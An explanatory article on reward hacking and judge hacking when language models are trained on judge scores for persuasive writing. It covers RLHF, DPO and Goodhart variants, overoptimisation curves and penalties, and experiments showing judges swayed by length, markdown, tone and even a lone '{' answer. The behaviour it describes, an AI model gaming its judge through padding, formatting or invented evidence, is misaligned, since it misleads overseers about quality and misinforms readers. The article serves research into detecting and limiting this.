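# Persuasive text optimised against judge scores: how judging criteria get exploited

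## The writer, the judge and the criteria

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a vast body of human writing. Developers then train it further to write what users want. For an essay, a summary or a piece of advocacy, nobody can define in code what users want, so developers rely on scores from a judge, which may be a person or another language model. They either keep the texts the judge rates highest or adjust the model until its texts rate higher. This works as long as the ratings match the quality of the writing. When they don't, the model can learn to get high ratings without writing well. Researchers call this reward hacking, and judge hacking when the gain comes from systematic errors in the judge. Persuasive writing is especially vulnerable because the skill that persuades readers can also persuade the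 judge.

Suppose, for example, that a city council is considering free buses. A model has to write a 200-word case that free buses would cut car traffic in the centre, and a judge gives the case up to ten points each for relevance, evidence and style. These are the criteria, and a list of criteria with weights is called a rubric. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model being trained is called the policy, so "policy" here refers to the writer, not the council's plan.

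The judge's total is the proxy score, the number that training or selection pushes up. A gold score is a more trusted measure of the same quality, which researchers use only to check the proxy. For the bus case, it might come from a few transport economists with a day to check every figure. No developer can afford that for each of the tens of thousands of texts in a training run, and even researchers often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a network that outputs one number for a text) and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model in the same role in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A gold score of this kind is still a model's estimate, and human labels are fallible too.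 Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent.

### How a score becomes pressure on the writer

The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged and applies pressure only through selection. The policy writes N versions of the bus case, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shows how far this moves the output from the model's ordinary writing. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for sixteen versions and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

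Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then have it write many pairs of bus cases, ask a person to pick the better case in each pair, and train a reward model to predict those picks. Finally, the model writes new cases, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more probable.

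The link from picks to scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. If case A has reward r(A) and case B has reward r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If texts A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The reward model is trained to assign rewards that make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. The policy is then trained to maximise the reward minus β times its KL divergence from the model it started as, so a larger β penalises drift more heavily.

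Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, the reward of a text equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That shared term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a training rule that needs only the policy, the starting model and the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the case the labeller chose and lowers that of its rival, with a larger step where the policy has the pair in the wrong order. No judge scores texts during training, but the judge's preferences are already in the data, so the policy learns confident openings if labellers kept picking the bus case that had one.

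Human labellers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to do it: the judge picks between two texts and a reward model learns from the picks, or the judge supplies the reward directly. In the direct version, the judge's prompt contains the rubric for the bus case. In a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly it is reinforced, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used groups of eight and a judge that accepts or rejects. By their formula, an answer that is the only one of eight to pass has an advantage of about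 2.5, while one of six that pass has about 0.5. A rare success therefore changes the policy more than a common one, whatever the judge's reason for accepting it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from a check that a computer can run, such as comparing the last number in a solution with the known answer. Elegant prose can't raise the reward from such a comparison. Rule-based checks still make mistakes. The one that Lyu and colleagues used as their gold standard differed from a hand audit on 5 of 200 answers, each time because it rejected a correct answer in the wrong format. The bus case has no answer key, so it can't be checked this way. Even in mathematics, a rule can't always identify a right answer, so developers often ask a language model to compare the answer with a reference, which reintroduces the errors of a model judge.

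### One text or two

A judge can rate a single text on a scale or say which of two is better. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests of how language models handle arguments, includes both kinds of task. Comparing texts avoids having to define what a seven out of ten means, but it loses information about absolute quality. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward for every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, as Rafailov and colleagues note in a lemma. A reward model trained on pairs can therefore rank bus cases, but its scores don't show whether the best one is good. If both cases in a pair rest on invented passenger figures, one still wins and training still moves towards it. A judge using an absolute scale could fail both if it noticed that the figures were invented.

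### What "argument quality" has meant

Scholars were developing criteria for judging arguments long before anyone trained a model on them. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) combined older theories into a taxonomy that *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls the most commonly adopted. It has three main dimensions. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for drawing it. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its target audience of the author's stance, or strengthens the agreement of those who already share it. Argumentation is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue sufficiently and in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections.

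This scheme distinguishes two kinds of relevance. A premise has local relevance if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion, and argumentation has global relevance if it helps people reach an ultimate conclusion on the issue. If a council is debating only who should pay for free buses, a proof that free buses load passengers faster is locally relevant to a claim about journey times but lacks global relevance because it doesn't help settle who pays. A judge that takes "relevance" to mean staying on the subject of buses applies neither criterion.

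Style is part of effectiveness. Wachsmuth and colleagues divide style into clarity (correct, largely unambiguous language without needless complexity or digression), appropriateness (wording that supports credibility and emotion and is proportionate to the issue) and arrangement (issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order). For language models, the list must also include format, meaning the headings, lists and emojis that Lambert describes as typical of modern answers.

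The taxonomy includes whether a premise is rationally worthy of belief, rather than whether it is true, because the truth is often unclear. Wachsmuth and colleagues also repeat an old question from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author, whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that deserves to. Researchers have not settled it. The survey *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) describes some researchers who object to equating quality with persuasion and others who define quality as a preference between arguments, which is close to what a pairwise judge measures.

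Experts don't apply the criteria uniformly either. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 arguments from a debate website on each dimension, using a scale from 1 to 3. All three gave the same score for overall quality on 44% of the arguments. The best-matched pair of annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for overall quality and 0.26 for emotional appeal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A policy trained against a single judge will therefore learn some of that judge's own taste.

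Debating competitions have to score speeches numerically. The World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025) gives each main speech up to 40 marks for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. Content is the argument apart from its delivery, style is the way the speaker speaks, and strategy covers grasp of the issues, choice of priorities, structure and timing. A weak argument loses marks even if the other side never exposes it. A speaker who addresses the critical issues but answers them weakly should get poor marks for content and good marks for strategy. Judges must also set aside their specialised knowledge, so a transport economist may not mark down a case about buses for something only an economist would know. This is fair to teenage speakers, but it makes the marks a less reliable measure of whether a speech is true.

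The weights given to content and style can decide who wins. The World Schools Debating Championships' *Judging Debates in the World Schools Style* (2017) has judges use a narrow range of marks, only 24 to 32 for content and for style, and 12 to 16 for strategy. If one speaker gets 26 for content, 31 for style and 14 for strategy, and another gets 30, 26 and 14, the first wins by 71 to 70 despite having the weaker content. The Law Society of Scotland gives its school debates 60 marks for content and 40 for style. Rescaled to those weights, the same content and style marks come to 70 and 71, so the speaker with the better content wins. The Society also warns its judges that rewarding style over content is a common error. In training, such a tilt would affect the score of every text the policy wrote.

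### Persuasive, good, true and high-scoring

A text can be persuasive, argue well, reach a true conclusion or get a high score, and each of these can occur without the others. A persuasive text changes its readers' minds. A good argument has premises that are worth believing, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. A true conclusion agrees with the facts, whatever anyone has written in its favour. A score is the number a judge gave the text.

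A story about a nurse who walks home at night because she cannot afford the fare may persuade the council. But she has never owned a car, so her story is not evidence about traffic, and the text's claim about traffic may be false. A judge with a strict evidence criterion therefore gives the text a low total score.

Suppose an analyst argues that free buses would get drivers out of their cars. The analyst cites the best available survey, in which a third of drivers say they would switch, and answers the obvious objections. The buses become free but the drivers keep driving, so the conclusion was false even though the argument was good. The argument was also so dry that the councillors stopped reading it and the judge took off marks for style.

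Suppose free buses really would cut traffic, but the only reason the text gives is that the mayor of the next town likes them. The conclusion is true, but readers aren't convinced by that reason and shouldn't be.

A judge can give a high score to an answer with no merit. Lyu and colleagues submitted a single opening brace, the character "{", as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. One of their judges, a small model that other researchers had trained specifically to check answers, accepted it as correct on 63% of them.

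These are extremes, and in ordinary writing the four qualities tend to occur together. In the annotations by Wachsmuth and colleagues, cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, so a judge who marked only persuasiveness would have ranked those arguments fairly well for cogency. This is the reason for using a simple proxy. But people wrote those arguments, and no system had trained on the annotators' marks. Training optimises only the score, so persuasion, cogency and truth improve only while they remain correlated with it. For truth, the correlation can be weak from the start. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a judge scores plausibility when it sees an answer without a correct one to compare it with.

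### Why an accurate judge can fail on texts chosen to please it

A judge's accuracy is an average over some collection of texts, usually ordinary ones. Selecting the highest-scoring text favours those the judge overrates, so readers can meet its errors more often even though the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose the judge of the bus cases is right about 99 texts in 100 and gives top marks to the other one, which contains invented figures. A reader who sees one random case meets that error 1% of the time. With best-of-16, there is a 15% chance that the batch contains at least one such case, which then wins. With best-of-100, the chance is 63%.

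Training adds a further problem, because the policy can start producing texts unlike any in the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy will then write past the point where length helps. In their experiments, the gold score first rose with optimisation and later fell. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

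Among the judges that Lyu and colleagues studied, ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. The six they measured had a balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers. The judge that accepted the brace on 63% of problems scored 0.979, while the model it derives from scored 0.933 and accepted the brace on only 13%. When the same starting policies trained against each on hard problems, the more accurate judge was exploited in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The researchers had planted the empty answers in the policy's fine-tuning data because the untouched model gave answers of this kind only 19 times in 174,760. Control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. Exploitation therefore requires both a flaw in the judge and a policy that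 produces the flawed text often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy among texts that the reward model scores accurately. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model. Constants aside, a developer with ten thousand comparisons would need a hundred million to double that distance.

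## Why a higher score can come with a worse text

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Goodhart's law now covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but need different remedies, and ordinary noise can't by itself make texts worse as their scores rise.

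Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. The judge of the bus cases rewards some phrases for no good reason, so the text with the highest score is probably a good one that also happens to contain them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches texts unlike those used to check the score, for example when a policy writes past the point where length helps. The relationship between length and quality may always have been a curve that looked straight over the observed range, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or the relationship itself may change outside that range, for instance if the policy runs out of real statistics and fills the extra space with invented ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between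 interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart arises when somebody changes the measured feature directly. Among human-written bus cases, those with more citations may well be better, because writers who have read the research both cite more and argue better. Picking the most heavily cited case is therefore a sensible shortcut. Adding citations to a weak case doesn't improve it, because nobody has done the reading that made the other cases good. Reinforcement learning can push a policy to add citations in this way, because it reinforces them whether or not the argument improves.

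Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. A bus company that knows the judge rewards cited reports can publish reports for the policy to cite. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect in this category. It is named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Training on a score has the same structure as the bounty, because the developer ties the reward to a measure and the policy raises the measure in a way the developer never considered. The comparison is loose for a small model that finds a high-scoring habit by chance, and closer for a model that can work out what its judge rewards.

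### How much of a high score is error

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let a bus case's score be its quality plus an independent error for style, and let both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning text scores about 3.5. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the quality to expect behind such a score, which with both means at zero reduces to

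expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the winner's quality is half its score, or about 1.8. A perfect judge would have picked a text with quality 2.5. If style sways the judge more, so that the error has variance 4, the winner's score rises to about 5.6 but its quality falls to about 1.1, a fifth of the score.

Drawing more texts still helps with either judge. The best of 10,000 under the first judge scores about 5.4 and has an expected quality of 2.7. A developer who knew the two variances could also discount every score to get an unbiased forecast of quality, without changing which text wins. Gao and colleagues note that if this kind of noise were the only problem, quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments it eventually fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or another variant was involved.

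How much a very high score reveals about quality depends on the distribution of the scoring errors. Under a bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score nearly always requires some real quality as well. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error, and the text's quality is just average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for errors that are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the texts that reach it falls back to the average of all texts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, score and quality are negatively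 correlated among the top scores.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't prevent this. Suppose that in the starting model's texts the chance of a scoring error above x is 1/x². A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its texts, and otherwise writes as before, gains at least 10 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, compared with 1.8 for a modest best-of-16. If the policy instead produces errors above a million in one text out of 100,000, it gains as much with a divergence of about 0.00015. Almost all its texts are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the end result in their theorem is only that the optimisation brings no improvement.

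They also checked whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with two open models and used the larger one to score a further 16,000 texts from a chat model. The distributions mostly looked close to normal, with one ambiguous case. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only small gains. Using the best string 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, despite a very large KL divergence of about 13. So the catastrophe probably didn't happen to the reward models of that period. It also can't happen in its pure form to a judge with a maximum mark, such as 30 points for the bus case, because a bounded score has no tail. But a maximum doesn't help if a worthless text receives full marks, as the opening brace did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

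For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can rise without limit as the penalty is relaxed, but only if error and quality are independent. They doubt that this independence holds in practice, and for persuasive writing they are right to doubt it. In a 200-word bus case, each sentence written to please the judge leaves less room for evidence, so a policy can raise the error by lowering the quality.

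### When a gain counts as reward hacking

Researchers have disagreed about how to define reward hacking exactly. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

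If no such two policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

An example adapted from one of theirs, about a robot that cleans three rooms, shows how demanding this is. Suppose a text's true value is one point each for being relevant, giving evidence and being clear. If a rubric scores only relevance and evidence, no text can outscore another that is worth more. But a language model's texts vary, so policies have to be compared by their averages. Suppose one policy always writes relevant cases that are unclear and give no evidence. It averages 1 on the rubric and 1 in true value. Another policy never gives evidence and is always clear, but only half its cases are relevant. It averages 0.5 on the rubric and 1.5 in true value, so training on the rubric favours the worse policy.

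Skalse and colleagues prove that examples of this sort are almost impossible to avoid. Over the set of all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. If policies can be mixed freely, mixing the best with the worst in varying proportions produces a scale of values, and any other policy matches some point on it. If its point under the proxy differs from its point under the true reward, a mixture between the two points beats it on one reward and loses to it on the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. For any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, but a developer has no assurance that their rubric is such a proxy.

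The result is less alarming than it sounds because the definition counts policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which for a language model means the texts it writes before this training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training on the true reward with its sign reversed, where quality falls but no reasonable measure has been hacked. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys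 under ordinary human driving. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

This definition has a drawback for anyone training a writer. A policy can improve, pass its best point and then lose half of the improvement without counting as hacking. The stage from the best point onwards is over-optimisation, and researchers can measure its extent.

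### The measured curves

Many developers had seen over-optimisation before 2022. To measure it, Gao and colleagues had their gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score along the way. For distance they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score, R, followed

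best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early benefit of optimisation, and b describes the damage that builds up with distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested it by extending the experiment to 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

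With invented coefficients a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the best-of-N curve gives these values:

| Texts sampled | KL divergence | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.59 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 0.625 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.58 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2.5 here, so sixty thousand samples yield slightly less quality than a hundred. Hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it would begin only past d = 5, which no developer will reach by sampling. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), which would be about 55 with the same coefficients, though the fitted coefficients differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a given improvement and peaked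 at a somewhat higher gold score, so knowing a safe distance for one method is of little help in choosing one for the other.

Gao and colleagues attributed a shortfall in the coefficient *a* to regressional Goodhart and *b* mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for models that could.

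Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern and extended it to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that true quality can follow four patterns under selection methods like best-of-N. It may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the outset, or fall first and recover later. These results don't depend on the proxy being a reward model, and a written rubric or a judge that reasons before scoring is also a proxy.

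Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and finding, for each, the N up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. For their smallest proxy, a fit on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 57.1% for a fit on M itself. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so for that proxy the data establish that growth is very slow more firmly than they establish the square root. By this formula, even an increase in comparisons large enough to double the useful KL divergence raises the gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to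 future work, so theirs is a revision of the synthetic curves.

### Stopping early and staying close

To stop optimising when quality peaks, a developer has to know where the peak is, and the proxy score keeps rising past it. The KL divergence alone doesn't show the peak either. If b had been 0.15 instead of 0.1 in the invented example, quality would have peaked at about 43 samples instead of 1,400, and a developer looking only at KL divergence could not have told the two cases apart. To estimate a and b, the developer needs gold scores at several distances. The experiments above all located their peaks this way, using a gold model that could score as many texts as the researchers wanted.

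Human marking is a more expensive gold measure. Suppose the transport economists' marks for the selected bus cases have a standard deviation of 1. To distinguish the gain of 0.59 at a hundred samples from the peak of 0.625, they would have to mark about 6,000 texts from each group. That precision isn't necessary near the peak, where the curve is flat and stopping slightly early or late loses little quality. Marking a few hundred texts at intervals would reveal a large fall. But it might also mislead a developer whose policy gets worse before it improves, because stopping at the first drop would forgo the later improvement.

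The usual alternative is a penalty on distance. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping. At the same distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. Laidlaw and colleagues report a result that looks much better. Their starting language model had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty and rose to 16.81 after training with a KL penalty. The findings are compatible because a penalty that halts the policy near the peak true reward prevents the collapse, as would stopping training there. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best of several penalty strengths, and identifying the best one requires measuring the true reward.

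They argue for a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence. If the policy makes a text 1,000 times more probable than before, that ratio enters the KL divergence as log 1,000, or 6.9, but enters the chi-squared divergence as 999. The penalty on strange texts therefore grows quickly. In the language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty produced a true reward of 16.94, which was 0.13 higher than with the KL penalty. That lead is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs, so most of the benefit came from having any well-tuned penalty.

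The theoretical case for it is stronger. Measure every improvement in standard deviations of the starting model's texts, and let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on those texts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

This bound is attractive because estimating r requires gold scores only for ordinary texts, which the economists could mark before training starts. But the guarantee disappears quickly as the number of candidates grows. If r is 0.8 and the scores are normal, best-of-16 has a chi-squared divergence of about 7.3 and a guaranteed improvement of 0.19. For best-of-100, the divergence is about 49 and no improvement is guaranteed, even though the actual improvement in the purely regressional case would be 2.0. A developer who stayed within the bound would be safe but would give up most of the available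 gain.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the chi-squared penalty when selecting answers, by accepting or rejecting samples, and requires no training. It proves that this method achieves the best possible result within its framework. Ordinary best-of-N does so only if N is well chosen and the starting model covers good answers very thoroughly. Even the best method is limited by how well the starting model covers good answers and by the reward model's average squared error.

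Developers can also retrain the judge on fresh labels during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run of length d into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They assume, without testing, that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Retraining would reduce the extremal damage but not the regressional damage. Each stage also needs new labels, so avoiding the peak requires more of the trusted judgement that was already scarce.

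This assumes that the gold measure doesn't share the proxy's mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training a policy directly on their "true" reward model because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack that model too. If a developer replaces the economists with a second language model that rewards confident openings as much as the first does, both scores will keep rising while the bus cases get worse.

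## How style earns credit apart from content

Style is everything in a text that can change while its claims and evidence stay the same, including a confident opening, length, layout, fluency, tone and signs of authority. If a model puts the bus case under headings, or says in three sentences what it had said in one, the council has no more reason to expect less traffic.

Some improvements in style still deserve credit. Suppose the bus case cites two surveys, one of drivers and one of existing passengers, and a rewrite makes clear which survey supports which claim. The claims and figures are the same, but a councillor can now notice that the main claim relies on the wrong survey. A judge should reward this kind of clarity, even when it exposes a weakness, because it helps readers check the text.

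Hedging is harder to classify as style or content. "Free buses will cut traffic" commits the writer to more than "free buses will probably cut traffic" does. If the only evidence is a single survey, "probably" is accurate information about how far the council can rely on the claim. A hedge is therefore content when it matches the evidence, and only tone when the writer adds it to every sentence out of habit. Signs of authority divide in much the same way, since a reference that the council can look up is evidence and "leading experts agree" is not.

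Changing style is often the easiest way for a policy in training to raise its score. Headings and a firm tone suit almost any prompt, so every batch of training can reinforce them, whereas a fact about bus fares improves only texts about buses. Like citations, these features often accompany quality in ordinary writing, so adding them to a weak text to raise its score is another case of causal Goodhart. A judge can also notice style just by reading the text, but to check a claim that a third of drivers said they would switch, it needs the survey, which a model judge often doesn't have.

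### From essay machines to reward models

Testing companies met this problem long before chatbots. The Educational Testing Service built e-rater, which estimates an essay's quality from measurable features of the writing. For *Stumping e-rater* (2001), Powers and colleagues invited people to try to fool it, and one of them got a high mark by writing a few paragraphs and repeating them many times. Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, later worked with students on a generator that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. Reinforcement learning can find such weak points by trial, without a person having to work them out.

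Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained in this comparison. The figure was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions.

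Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Extra length alone can't explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target. The annotators were language models and may have been biased towards longer answers.

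Singhal and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by balancing the WebGPT pairs by length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Most of what it had learned about those preferences was apparently length. A stronger KL penalty kept the answers short, but about 85% of the much smaller gain in reward still came from length.

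A judge given written criteria can weight them in ways the instructions didn't specify. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked model judges to score answers for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and to give an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the correlation with overall scores, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, since a judge may favour an answer for another reason and then rate its style highly.

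The edits to the answers are better evidence. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, whereas rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and an answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly right. Even so, few users would consider sarcasm seven times as serious as a false statement about the main point.

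### Holding the content fixed

More recent experiments compare versions of the same text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with identical content. One answer was in plain prose and the other in markdown (a notation for headings, lists and bold type). The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown, so 0 means no bias and 1 means markdown always won. A second set paired answers with versions that were about 2.8 times as long but no better.

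Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested whether changes in style alter judges' verdicts on questions that have a right answer. Seven judges chose between a correct answer and one containing a planted error in 2,092 pairs covering medicine, law, science and other fields. When a model rewrote both answers in a more formal and authoritative tone, the judges kept the same verdict in 90.6% to 98.0% of pairs. When it doubled the length of the wrong answer alone, they kept it in 58.6% to 94.1%. These results don't establish that length matters more than tone, because the tone change applied to both answers and its effects could have cancelled out, while only the wrong answer was lengthened.

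Most of the judges appear in both experiments:

| Judge | Bias towards markdown (Soumik) | Bias towards the longer answer (Soumik) | Same verdict after padding the wrong answer (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (4.5 in the last column) | +0.68 | −0.12 | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.0% |
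| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 66.7% |

Some preference for markdown would be justified if it is easier to read, but the judges' preference was clearly out of proportion. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Thirty pairs are too few to settle how much people value layout. On length, all five judges also chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time. Judges with a bias towards length were therefore rewarding something that is often useful, but they also rewarded it when it wasn't.

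GPT-4o had almost no preference for length between equally good answers, yet padding the wrong answer changed a third of its verdicts. It picked the correct answer in about nine out of ten unpadded pairs, but it was right both with and without padding in only 62% of pairs. Perhaps the padding hid the error without making the answer more attractive. Either way, a policy trained on these verdicts would be rewarded for the longer wrong answer.

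Longer text doesn't always score higher. *LLM-REVal* found in 2025 that language models reviewing scientific papers favoured those written by language models, which were shorter than the human-written ones and used more complex words. The two groups of papers also differed in content, so the preference can't be attributed to style alone.

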